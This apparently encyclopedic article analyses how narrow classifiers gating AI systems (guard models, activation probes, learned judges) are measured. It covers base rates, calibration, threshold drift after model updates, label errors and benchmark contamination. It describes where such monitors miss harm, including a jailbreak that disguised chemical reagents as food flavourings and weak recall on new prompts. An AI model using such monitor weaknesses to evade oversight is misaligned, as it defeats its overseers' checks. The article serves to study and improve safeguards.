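# Reliability of narrow learned classifiers used as gates in AI oversight

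## What a gate is and how its errors are counted

In AI oversight, a gate is a classifier whose verdict decides what happens next to another model's input or output. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, which for a gate are usually harmful and harmless. Developers train gates for one narrow job, such as recognising requests for help with a biological weapon, and place them around a much larger general-purpose model, called the monitored model. They use gates because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past those refusals. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives that weakness as the reason for running separate safeguards alongside the model.

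Gates often score almost perfectly on the test sets their developers built but much worse on the inputs they receive in use. How informative a test score is depends on how the gate works, which errors the score includes and where the test cases came from.

### From request to action

Suppose a user asks Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 how to modify a virus. The gate gives the request a score between 0 and 1, say 0.83. The developer has already set a threshold of, say, 0.60, so the gate flags the request. If the score had been 0.45, the gate would have let the request through to the monitored model.

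The gate's decisions are based on a policy, a written definition of what it should catch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff write a collection of rules, develop training data from those rules, and train the classifier on the data.

Several things can follow a flag. On Fable 5, the user's biology request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. On Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, dual-use virology requests fall back to a weaker model, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked outright. A flag can also send the case to a person. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess the accounts and conversations that the company's automated systems flag. In an arrangement called a cascade, a flag sends the case to a second gate that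 takes more compute to run.

The consequences of a mistake depend on what the gate does with the request. A harmless request sent to a weaker model still gets an answer, a blocked one gets none, and one sent to a reviewer takes up that person's time.

A gate also needs a rule for what happens when it malfunctions. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard* describes software that turns the text output of the WildGuard classifier into pass or fail. If the software cannot find a required verdict in the text, it returns "fail", which engineers call failing closed.

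### Where a gate can sit

A gate on the input can stop a request before the monitored model uses any computation on it. However, it sees only the request, and some requests look innocent until the answer appears. A gate on the output can use the answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* notes that the same classifier may pass a prompt and then flag it once the response is available.

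Checking the output alone can also mislead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question. Anthropic's remedy is a gate on the whole exchange. It scores the prompt first, then the response in small batches as the model produces it, each time with the conversation so far as context. Anthropic checks files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag.

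Gates are also used during training, when no user is present. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains one such method, rejection sampling. The model writes many answers to the same prompt, a second model ranks them, and developers train on only the best. If the gate accepts a bad answer, the error reaches users indirectly, because the next version of the model learns to imitate that answer.

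### Guard models, activation probes and learned judges

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) to label text as allowed or forbidden. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one from Meta. Specialists labeled 13,997 prompts and responses under six categories of risk, and the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three quarters of them. The model receives the policy's categories and the conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word.

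Training sets have since grown a great deal. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports a training set of over 1.19 million samples, partly labelled by people and partly synthetic. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which each operator can count as safe or unsafe.

An activation probe does not read text at all. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Google's Gemini. They ran labelled prompts through the model, saved the activations from one of its middle layers, and fitted probes to predict the labels. The simplest design has the form

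score = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where x̄ is the average activation over all tokens, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until attacks score near 1 and harmless prompts near 0.

A learned judge grades another model's outputs, either to evaluate that model or to supply a training signal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a judge that grades answers to jailbreak prompts. Its developers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a Google model small enough for a single graphics processor, on 14,896 responses. GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model, had graded these responses from 1 to 5 using a written rubric. A judge trained this way learns to reproduce the larger model's grades, presumably including its mistakes. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) instead trains its judge so that the probability of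 the answer "Yes" approaches a graded label.

Other judges learn from comparisons. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single number r, with the standard Bradley-Terry formula. The formula sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), and training raises that probability for the answer people preferred. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of the probabilities. A developer who wants to accept every answer above a fixed score therefore has to work out separately what that score means.

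Developers keep gates small mainly because of cost and delay. A gate on live traffic runs on every request, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that a monitor as capable as the monitored model could double the cost. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest of three available base models partly for this reason. Probes are even cheaper because they reuse activations that the monitored model already computes, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) explains.

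An input gate can delay the first word of the answer, and an output gate has to keep pace with text that appears on the user's screen as the model generates it. A classifier that needs the finished answer cannot do this, so the Qwen team made a second version of its guard model that scores each token as it arrives.

The alternative to a narrow gate is a general reasoning model that reads the policy for every case. OpenAI publishes one, gpt-oss-safeguard. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that the model can take a lot of time and computation, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that, in its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive areas and a reasoning model to review only that content.

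### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a gate with a fixed threshold classifies 1,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A confusion table sorts the exchanges by whether they are harmful and what the gate did.

| | Gate flags | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these cells:

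- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the gate flags: 45/900, or 5%.
- The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through: 10/100, or 10%.
- Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches: 90/100, or 90%. It always equals one minus the miss rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful: 90/135, or about 67%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that the lower of the two pulls down: (2 × 90)/(2 × 90 + 45 + 10), or about 0.77.

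The false positive rate and the miss rate each use a single row of the table. Precision and F1 combine the rows, so they also depend on the base rate (the share of all cases that are harmful, 10% here) and fall when harm is rare. F1 also weighs precision and recall equally, which is a drawback for gates. Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) object in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* that people who run detectors usually care about one much more than the other.

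The pair of error rates, 5% and 10%, is the gate's operating point, and it applies only to a particular threshold and population. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Developers balance these errors in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their gate would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss.

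To compare gates without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that the gate scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calculating it normally requires the gate's scores. If the gate in the table gave only verdicts, it would rank a random pair of one harmful and one harmless case correctly with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and tie them with probability 0.14. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.925.

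A single number for the whole curve can hide the part that matters. Imagine two gates:

- Gate A scores 80% of harmful cases above every harmless case. The other 20% get scores spread exactly like those of harmless cases.
- Gate B scores every harmful case above the lower four fifths of harmless cases, but cannot tell harmful cases from the top fifth.

Both have an AUC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Their miss rates have little in common.

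| False positive rate | Miss rate, gate A | Miss rate, gate B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20.0% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 19.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 19.0% | 75.0% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 0% |

If an operator can tolerate flagging only 1% of harmless requests, A works as a gate and B is almost useless. B is the better choice if the operator can send 20% of harmless requests to a cheap second check, because at that rate it misses no harmful requests.

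Most gates on live traffic have to work near the top of that table. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives an example from network intrusion detection. If the highest tolerable false positive rate is one in 10,000, then 99.99% of the area under the curve describes thresholds that nobody would use. Škvára and colleagues discuss two better measures. One is recall at a stated false positive rate, which anti-virus makers use. The other is the area under only the left-hand end of the curve.

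### When use differs from the test

All these figures come from a test set, and they apply in use only if the test cases are drawn at random from the same source as the cases the gate will classify. The only uncertainty is then random sampling error, which statistics can bound. For example, ten misses among 100 harmful test cases are compatible with a true miss rate between about 5% and 18%, and a larger test set narrows that range. If the source is different, the bound does not apply to the gate's error rates in use, however large the test set.

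Researchers call such a difference distribution shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it through the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with label y. Shift occurs whenever p(x, y) differs between training and use. They separate three pure forms:

- In covariate shift the inputs change: p(x) differs while p(y|x), the chance that a given input is harmful, stays the same. A gate trained on short chat messages starts to receive whole code repositories.
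- In prior probability shift, or label shift, the share of harmful cases changes: p(y) differs while p(x|y), the mix of inputs within each class, stays the same. Developers test a gate on a set that is half harmful and then run it on traffic where one request in 10,000 is.
- In concept shift the meaning of the label changes: p(y|x) differs while p(x) stays the same. The developer rewrites the policy to allow questions about vaccine production that the old policy told the gate to flag.

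Each form of change affects different measures. If only the share of harmful cases changes, precision changes but the false positive rate and the miss rate stay the same. If the inputs change, any of the measures can change, because a gate may do well on one sort of text and badly on another. If what counts as harmful changes, some correct verdicts become errors even though every score stays the same.

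Real shifts rarely take one pure form. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that researchers have criticised the pure forms as insufficient for common tasks, and analyses shifts that combine a change in inputs with a change in shares. A gate that moves to a new product could easily face both changes at once, along with a revised policy.

An operator can check whether the inputs have changed without labelling anything. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it can separate them, the inputs have changed. This test can't detect a shift in which the correct labels change but the inputs don't. The chapter's extreme case is a world in which every cat becomes a dog and every dog a cat while the pictures stay the same. The operator would need new labels to find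 the switch.

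## Thresholds, rare harms and what a flag means

An operator who sees a flag wants to know how likely the case is to be harmful. On live traffic, that probability, called the gate's precision, can be below 2% even when the false positive and false negative rates both look low.

### Precision when harm is rare

Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate. Harmful cases that the gate flags make up a share πR of all traffic, and harmless cases that it flags make up (1 − π)F. Bayes' rule gives precision as the harmful part of the total:

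precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a service handles one million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its gate has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The gate flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

| Population of one million | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic, 100 harmful | 0.5% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
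| Live traffic, 100 harmful | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Benchmark, half harmful | 0.5% | 450,000 | 2,500 | 99.4% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same gate. On live traffic, catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise its precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of its flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

The same problem arises in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector flagged all 20 of those records and 1 in 100,000 of the harmless ones, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones, only about 2% would be.

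Axelsson worried most about the person who receives the alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. If reviewers start to dismiss flags out of habit, the system as a whole catches less than the gate's recall suggests.

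It is hard to check the formula against real cases, because the operator usually doesn't know which flags are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found an exception in finance. They had a detector that searched stock-index futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and official records of when the announcements really happened. They compared three sets of candidate dates:

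- Every date in one set had a real announcement, and precision was 100%.
- In another set 82% of dates did, and precision was 91%.
- In the last set only 10.5% did, and precision was 18.3%.

Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for the last set, whereas averaging the two high figures would have given 95.5%. The detector's false positive rate was about 36%, but no one could have measured it on the set with no false candidates.

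### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

Whether 15% precision is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the rule that a decision-maker should pick the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, c_F the cost of flagging a harmless exchange and c_M the cost of passing a harmful one. If correct decisions cost nothing, passing the exchange costs p × c_M on average and flagging it costs (1 − p) × c_F. The gate should therefore flag when p is at least

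p* = c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false flag, p* is 1%. If the two cost the same, it is 50%.

An operator can use similar arithmetic to decide whether a gate is worth running. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the gate in the example blocks 5,000 harmless exchanges a day to stop 90 harmful ones. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 56 times as bad as a wrongful block. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, the figure falls to 5.6. If the two errors were equally bad, the operator would do better without the gate, since there would be 100 errors a day instead of about 5,000 at the higher rate.

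Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a miss is as bad as four wrongful blocks and a human review is a twentieth as bad as one. At 15% precision, blocking all 590 flagged items does more harm than good, because it wrongly blocks about 500 items and prevents about 90 misses, which are as bad as 360 wrongful blocks. If reviewers judge correctly and act in time, sending them the same flags prevents the same misses, and the reviews together are only as bad as about 30 wrongful blocks. A classifier can therefore be precise enough for escalation but not for blocking.

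Staff time limits how many flags reviewers can check. At five minutes a case, 590 flags a day take about 49 hours of work. The 5,090 flags from the gate with the higher false positive rate would take 424 hours, which would require more than fifty full-time reviewers.

For some harms, a miss could do thousands of times as much damage as a wrongful block. Blocking can then make sense even if only 2% of flagged exchanges are harmful, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a wide safety margin in biology. How much an error measure weights a single miss against a single false alarm depends on the base rate. Google's measure counts the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but if 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a single miss still counts about 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm.

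Costs and base rates also affect which gate to choose. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu compares models by

expected cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% and missed 9%. If λ is 1, Qwen is cheaper on the balanced test, but OLMo is cheaper once harmful content falls to 5% of the total. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen is cheaper at 5% too, at 0.22 against 0.36. An operator who counts all errors equally on traffic with little harm in it will tend to pick a gate that misses most of the harm.

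### When a score of 0.99 means 1%

The cost rule holds only if p is a true probability for the traffic that the gate receives. A gate's score often isn't, partly because harmful examples make up a much larger share of training sets than of real traffic. Elkan proves a correction for cases where only this base rate differs. The corrected odds, p / (1 − p), equal the odds from the score multiplied by the odds of harm in real traffic and divided by the odds of harm in the training set.

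If a gate was trained on data that were half harmful, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. In traffic where 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, those odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, to about 1 to 100. An operator who wants to flag every exchange with at least a 1% chance of being harmful would need a threshold of about 0.99. To flag only exchanges that are more likely harmful than not, the threshold would have to be 0.9999.

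This correction works only if the scores were accurate probabilities on the original data, a property called calibration. When a calibrated gate gives verdicts with 90% confidence, 90% of them are correct. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

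*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine guard models on twelve public datasets. On prompts, the average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. The models were mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration got worse under attack. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

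The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on one small dataset and used it on all the others. This helped little. Llama Guard's average error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3% and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%, while the error for MD-Judge, a guard model that checks answers, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

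Hu got much better results with the same method. Fitting one temperature per model cut the calibration error of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. These were not guard models, so the comparison is loose. The results were probably better because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, which came from the same mix of benchmarks. If that is right, an operator needs labelled examples from the gate's own traffic to calibrate it.

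A well-calibrated classifier can still be a poor gate. Of the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error and by far the highest miss rate. A strong classifier can also be overconfident. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard is among the strongest classifiers but has a high rate of wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence. Temperature scaling can't change how a gate ranks cases, and with the threshold at 0.5 it doesn't change any verdicts.

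### The same threshold on new data

A threshold that works on one dataset can work badly on another. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes on WildGuardMix, a public dataset with about 87,000 labelled training examples, many of them written to get past safeguards. They built both linear probes and polynomial probes, which add terms for combinations of activations. A polynomial probe can skip the extra terms when the simpler score is clear, which saves compute on easy cases.

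The best polynomial probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 98.3% on examples held back from the training data and 88.9% on WildGuardMix's separate test set. The researchers then took probes from another layer of the same model, kept the threshold at 0.5, and tested them on other datasets, including ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic, and OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about 31% of the texts are harmful.

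| Test set | Probe | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 79% | 33% | 13% |
| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 82% | 44% | 8% |
| OpenAI moderation | Linear | 85% | 54% | 33% |
| OpenAI moderation | Polynomial | 90% | 56% | 32% |

Recall was 99% or more on 200 prompts from HarmBench. All of the prompts were harmful, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a gate that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

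Oldfield and colleagues blame the low precision mainly on different definitions of harm. The probes flagged requests for bikini wallpapers and for a love story in which the girl dies, both labelled non-toxic in ToxicChat. This explanation fits the results on the OpenAI dataset, where the probes flagged a third of the texts labelled harmless. But much of the drop in precision on ToxicChat comes from its low share of toxic prompts. With the same recall and false positive rate, the polynomial probe would have 91% precision if half of the prompts were toxic.

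### Bad thresholds and bad rankings

When a gate does badly in a new setting, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the gate may be ranking harmless cases above harmful ones. A misplaced threshold is easy to fix. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple older type, usually give probabilities that are too extreme but tend to rank cases correctly, and recommends finding a new threshold by experiment.

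Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show that a model update can make a probe's threshold unreliable while barely changing how well the probe ranks prompts. An operator who monitors only the AUC can therefore miss the failure. They set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a related release without changing the probes. When they moved from the base version of Mistral 7B to its instruction-tuned version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Another Mistral update lowered scores, and recall fell from 74% to 37% while the AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

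The repair needed no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold to the score that 1% of them reached. In all nine cases where they report this repair, the average false positive rate came back to within 2% of its target.

The repair did not make the probes good at detecting harmful prompts. In the Mistral case with the big jump, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair, so the probe still missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts. Changing the threshold or temperature can't raise recall without causing more false alarms, because neither changes how the probe ranks the prompts. The developer would need better training data, a different layer or a stronger classifier.

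An operator can find out which problem a gate has by resetting the threshold on harmless cases from the new setting, then measuring recall on harmful cases from the same setting. Recall will be good if only the old threshold was wrong, but will stay poor if the classifier doesn't reliably score harmful cases above harmless ones.

Harmless cases are easy to get. When 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the share of all traffic that the gate flags is almost the same as its false positive rate. But setting a threshold for a low false positive rate requires many harmless cases. About ten of 1,000 harmless prompts score above a threshold set for a 1% rate, while getting ten above a threshold set for 0.05% takes 20,000 prompts. Harmful cases are harder to get because someone has to find and label them.

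### Users behind the average

Even a well-placed threshold can flag some users' harmless traffic too often, because a single threshold gives different false positive rates on different kinds of traffic. *Gate AI* (2026) proposes measuring this by finding, for each source of data, the threshold that would give the target false positive rate on that source alone, then reporting how widely these thresholds spread around the one in use. A wide spread means that the shared threshold misses the target rate on some sources.

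An average over all requests can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose a gate that blocks dangerous biology requests receives a million harmless requests a day, 5,000 of them from biology researchers.

| Users | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology researchers | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 995 | 0.1% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 4,995 | 0.5% |

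The gate blocks 80% of requests from the researchers, who may have the most legitimate use for the answers, even though its overall false positive rate, the 0.5% from the start of this section, looks tolerable. If the developer halved the false positive rate for everyone else, the average would fall to 0.45%, but the gate would still block 80% of the researchers' requests. Raising the threshold would help the researchers, but it would probably also let through harmful biology requests, which are likely to score in the same range.

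A developer can see the problem only by measuring the false positive rate separately for each group of users or type of request. Shire and Kim did this with the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but aren't. At one layer of Mistral 7B, a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts flagged 5.3% of the safe XSTest prompts. After the update to the instruction-tuned version, the same threshold flagged 48% of them.

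## What a near-perfect test score can show

A gate that classifies every test case correctly can still make errors in use, because a small test set may contain none of the cases it gets wrong. A near-perfect score is even harder to interpret if some labels are wrong or if the developer trained the gate on some of the test cases.

### How much a clean run proves

If a gate's true error rate is p and the test cases are independent, the chance that it classifies n of them without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

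upper bound ≈ 3/n

A clean run on 200 cases therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.5%. Each kind of error must be tested on cases where it can occur. If half of the 200 are harmful, the bound is 3% for both the miss rate and the false positive rate. To support a false positive rate below 0.05%, a gate would need a clean run on 6,000 harmless cases.

A test set that contains rewordings of the same prompt gives less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose 200 harmful prompts are really 20 requests, each in ten wordings, and a gate that catches one wording always catches the other nine. The test then has only 20 independent cases. If the gate catches them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 15%, rather than the 1.5% that 200 independent prompts would give.

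If nearly all the test cases belong to one class, a gate can score well without being able to tell the classes apart. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, compared their Polish safety classifier with a rival on 333 adversarial prompts, 322 of which involved crime. Pooled over five categories of harm, their classifier's F1 was 0.929 and the rival's was 0.903. A program that labelled every prompt as crime would have scored 0.910.

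### Wrong labels set a ceiling

If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a gate that makes no mistakes will score 98%. A gate can score higher only by agreeing with some of the wrong labels. For a test with two classes, the possible true error rates are:

| Score against the labels | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 99% | 1% to 3% |
| 98% | 0% to 4% |
| 97% | 1% to 5% |

If 2% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a gate with a perfect score is wrong about those cases, while a gate that scores 98% might be right about every case. Scores above 98% therefore can't show which gate is better.

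For safety datasets, 2% may be optimistic. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six benchmarks without seeing the original labels. Judging by Hu's agreement statistics, each model disagreed with the original labels on roughly 6% of items. *Protect* (2025), a paper from a company that sells safeguards, reports that a model disagreed with 20.9% of the original labels on 48,218 samples. Some of these disagreements will be the relabelling model's mistakes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used several models to relabel data from nine safety datasets, and people still had to settle 12,327 disputed cases.

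Some labels look wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that one dataset labels an answer safe even though it recommends cinnamon and raw egg as a treatment for diabetes.

Label errors can also hide a model's real failures, because people tend to blame the model's last few mistakes on the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned fifteen popular benchmarks for general language models. On the cleaned versions, the leading models of the time still failed some primary-school maths problems.

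A model that agrees with many wrong labels may have learned the test itself. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, four of which test learned judges and reward models. Stronger models usually agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones do, so they looked for items where this pattern was reversed. A strong model reviewed the 200 most suspicious items and classified 95% of them as mislabeled. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the method found, compared with 38% for its peers. Knowing the right answers would not help a model do this. Land and Bikel suggest that Skywork's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but its answers alone can't show which.

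### Rankings near the ceiling

If two gates have true error rates of 1% and 2%, they will average two and four errors on a test of 200 cases. If their errors are independent, the worse gate will match or beat the better one about 27% of the time.

Small tests are good enough when the differences between systems are large. Hu's main ranking covers models with F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.82, and the order was already stable with about 100 items per benchmark. When every system scores near 100%, a test may not separate them. *CourtGuard* compares four versions of a safety judge on each of two base models. All eight were at least 98% accurate on the AdvBenchM test set, but their accuracy on another set, JailJudge, ranged from 82% to 89%.

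Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this problem in 60 benchmarks for general language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models have statistically indistinguishable scores near the highest score that anyone has achieved. Their index of saturation is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when the top five are very close together. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

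That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a test with n cases as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 90% on 1,000 cases. Their formula gives an S of 0.56, while using all 1,000 cases would give almost exactly 0. When they redid the analysis with the full n, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed at the same level on their five-level saturation scale.

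Larger test sets were also less saturated, although this follows partly from the formula, since more cases mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

### When test cases reach the training data

Contamination means that test cases, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. Górski and colleagues found a clear case in their own classifier. They had used a published test set, PL-Guard, as a source of training data, and 899 of its 900 items ended up in the training set. The classifier's F1 for detecting unsafe text was 0.997 on PL-Guard. It was between 0.56 and 0.67 on four other public datasets, from which they had removed every exact match with the training data.

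Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the four datasets involve different tasks. In one, the "neutral" class consists of social media posts full of profanity, and the classifier flagged 85.5% of them. Górski and colleagues acknowledge that the check for exact matches would not find a reworded copy.

Reworded copies of test items in training data can matter a great deal. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, they found at least one training example that covered the same task in a different form. They also tried the filters that AI companies use to remove test items from training data, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

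They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on those questions, and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. It did not rise on a related benchmark, although Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that one. In another experiment, they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 in every 10,000 examples. Accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. If guard models behave the same way, deleting the leaked items from a test set will not be enough, because training on them also raises scores on the remaining items.

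Leaks also change which test items are informative. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear in training data than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer people copy them. The useful information in an old benchmark may then come from a few hard items, and the bound on the error rate depends on how many there are.

### Guard models on newly written prompts

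*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested whether public benchmarks overstate how well guard models perform. Young ran ten models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources: the JailbreakBench benchmark, two collections of jailbreaks, and ordinary conversations with chatbots. Young wrote the other 145 for the study and framed about half of them as academic research or corporate work.

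All nine models with separate published figures did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. Young suggests that contaminated training data may have inflated the public scores, and proposes judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise.

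However, the two sets of prompts differ in their share of harmless prompts as well as in age. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a model that passes almost everything will score much higher on the public set. Young also gives each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined, which makes it possible to estimate the model's recall on each set. The ranges below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

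| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains almost all of the 26-point drop for Llama-Guard-3-8B, which missed nearly four fifths of harmful prompts in both sets, but very little of the drop for Qwen3Guard.

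The paper gives a total of 1,445 prompts, but the counts in its dataset table add up to 1,545, and the extra 100 are all harmless. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test that left out JailbreakBench's 100 harmless prompts, so the recall figures above assume that those prompts were excluded.

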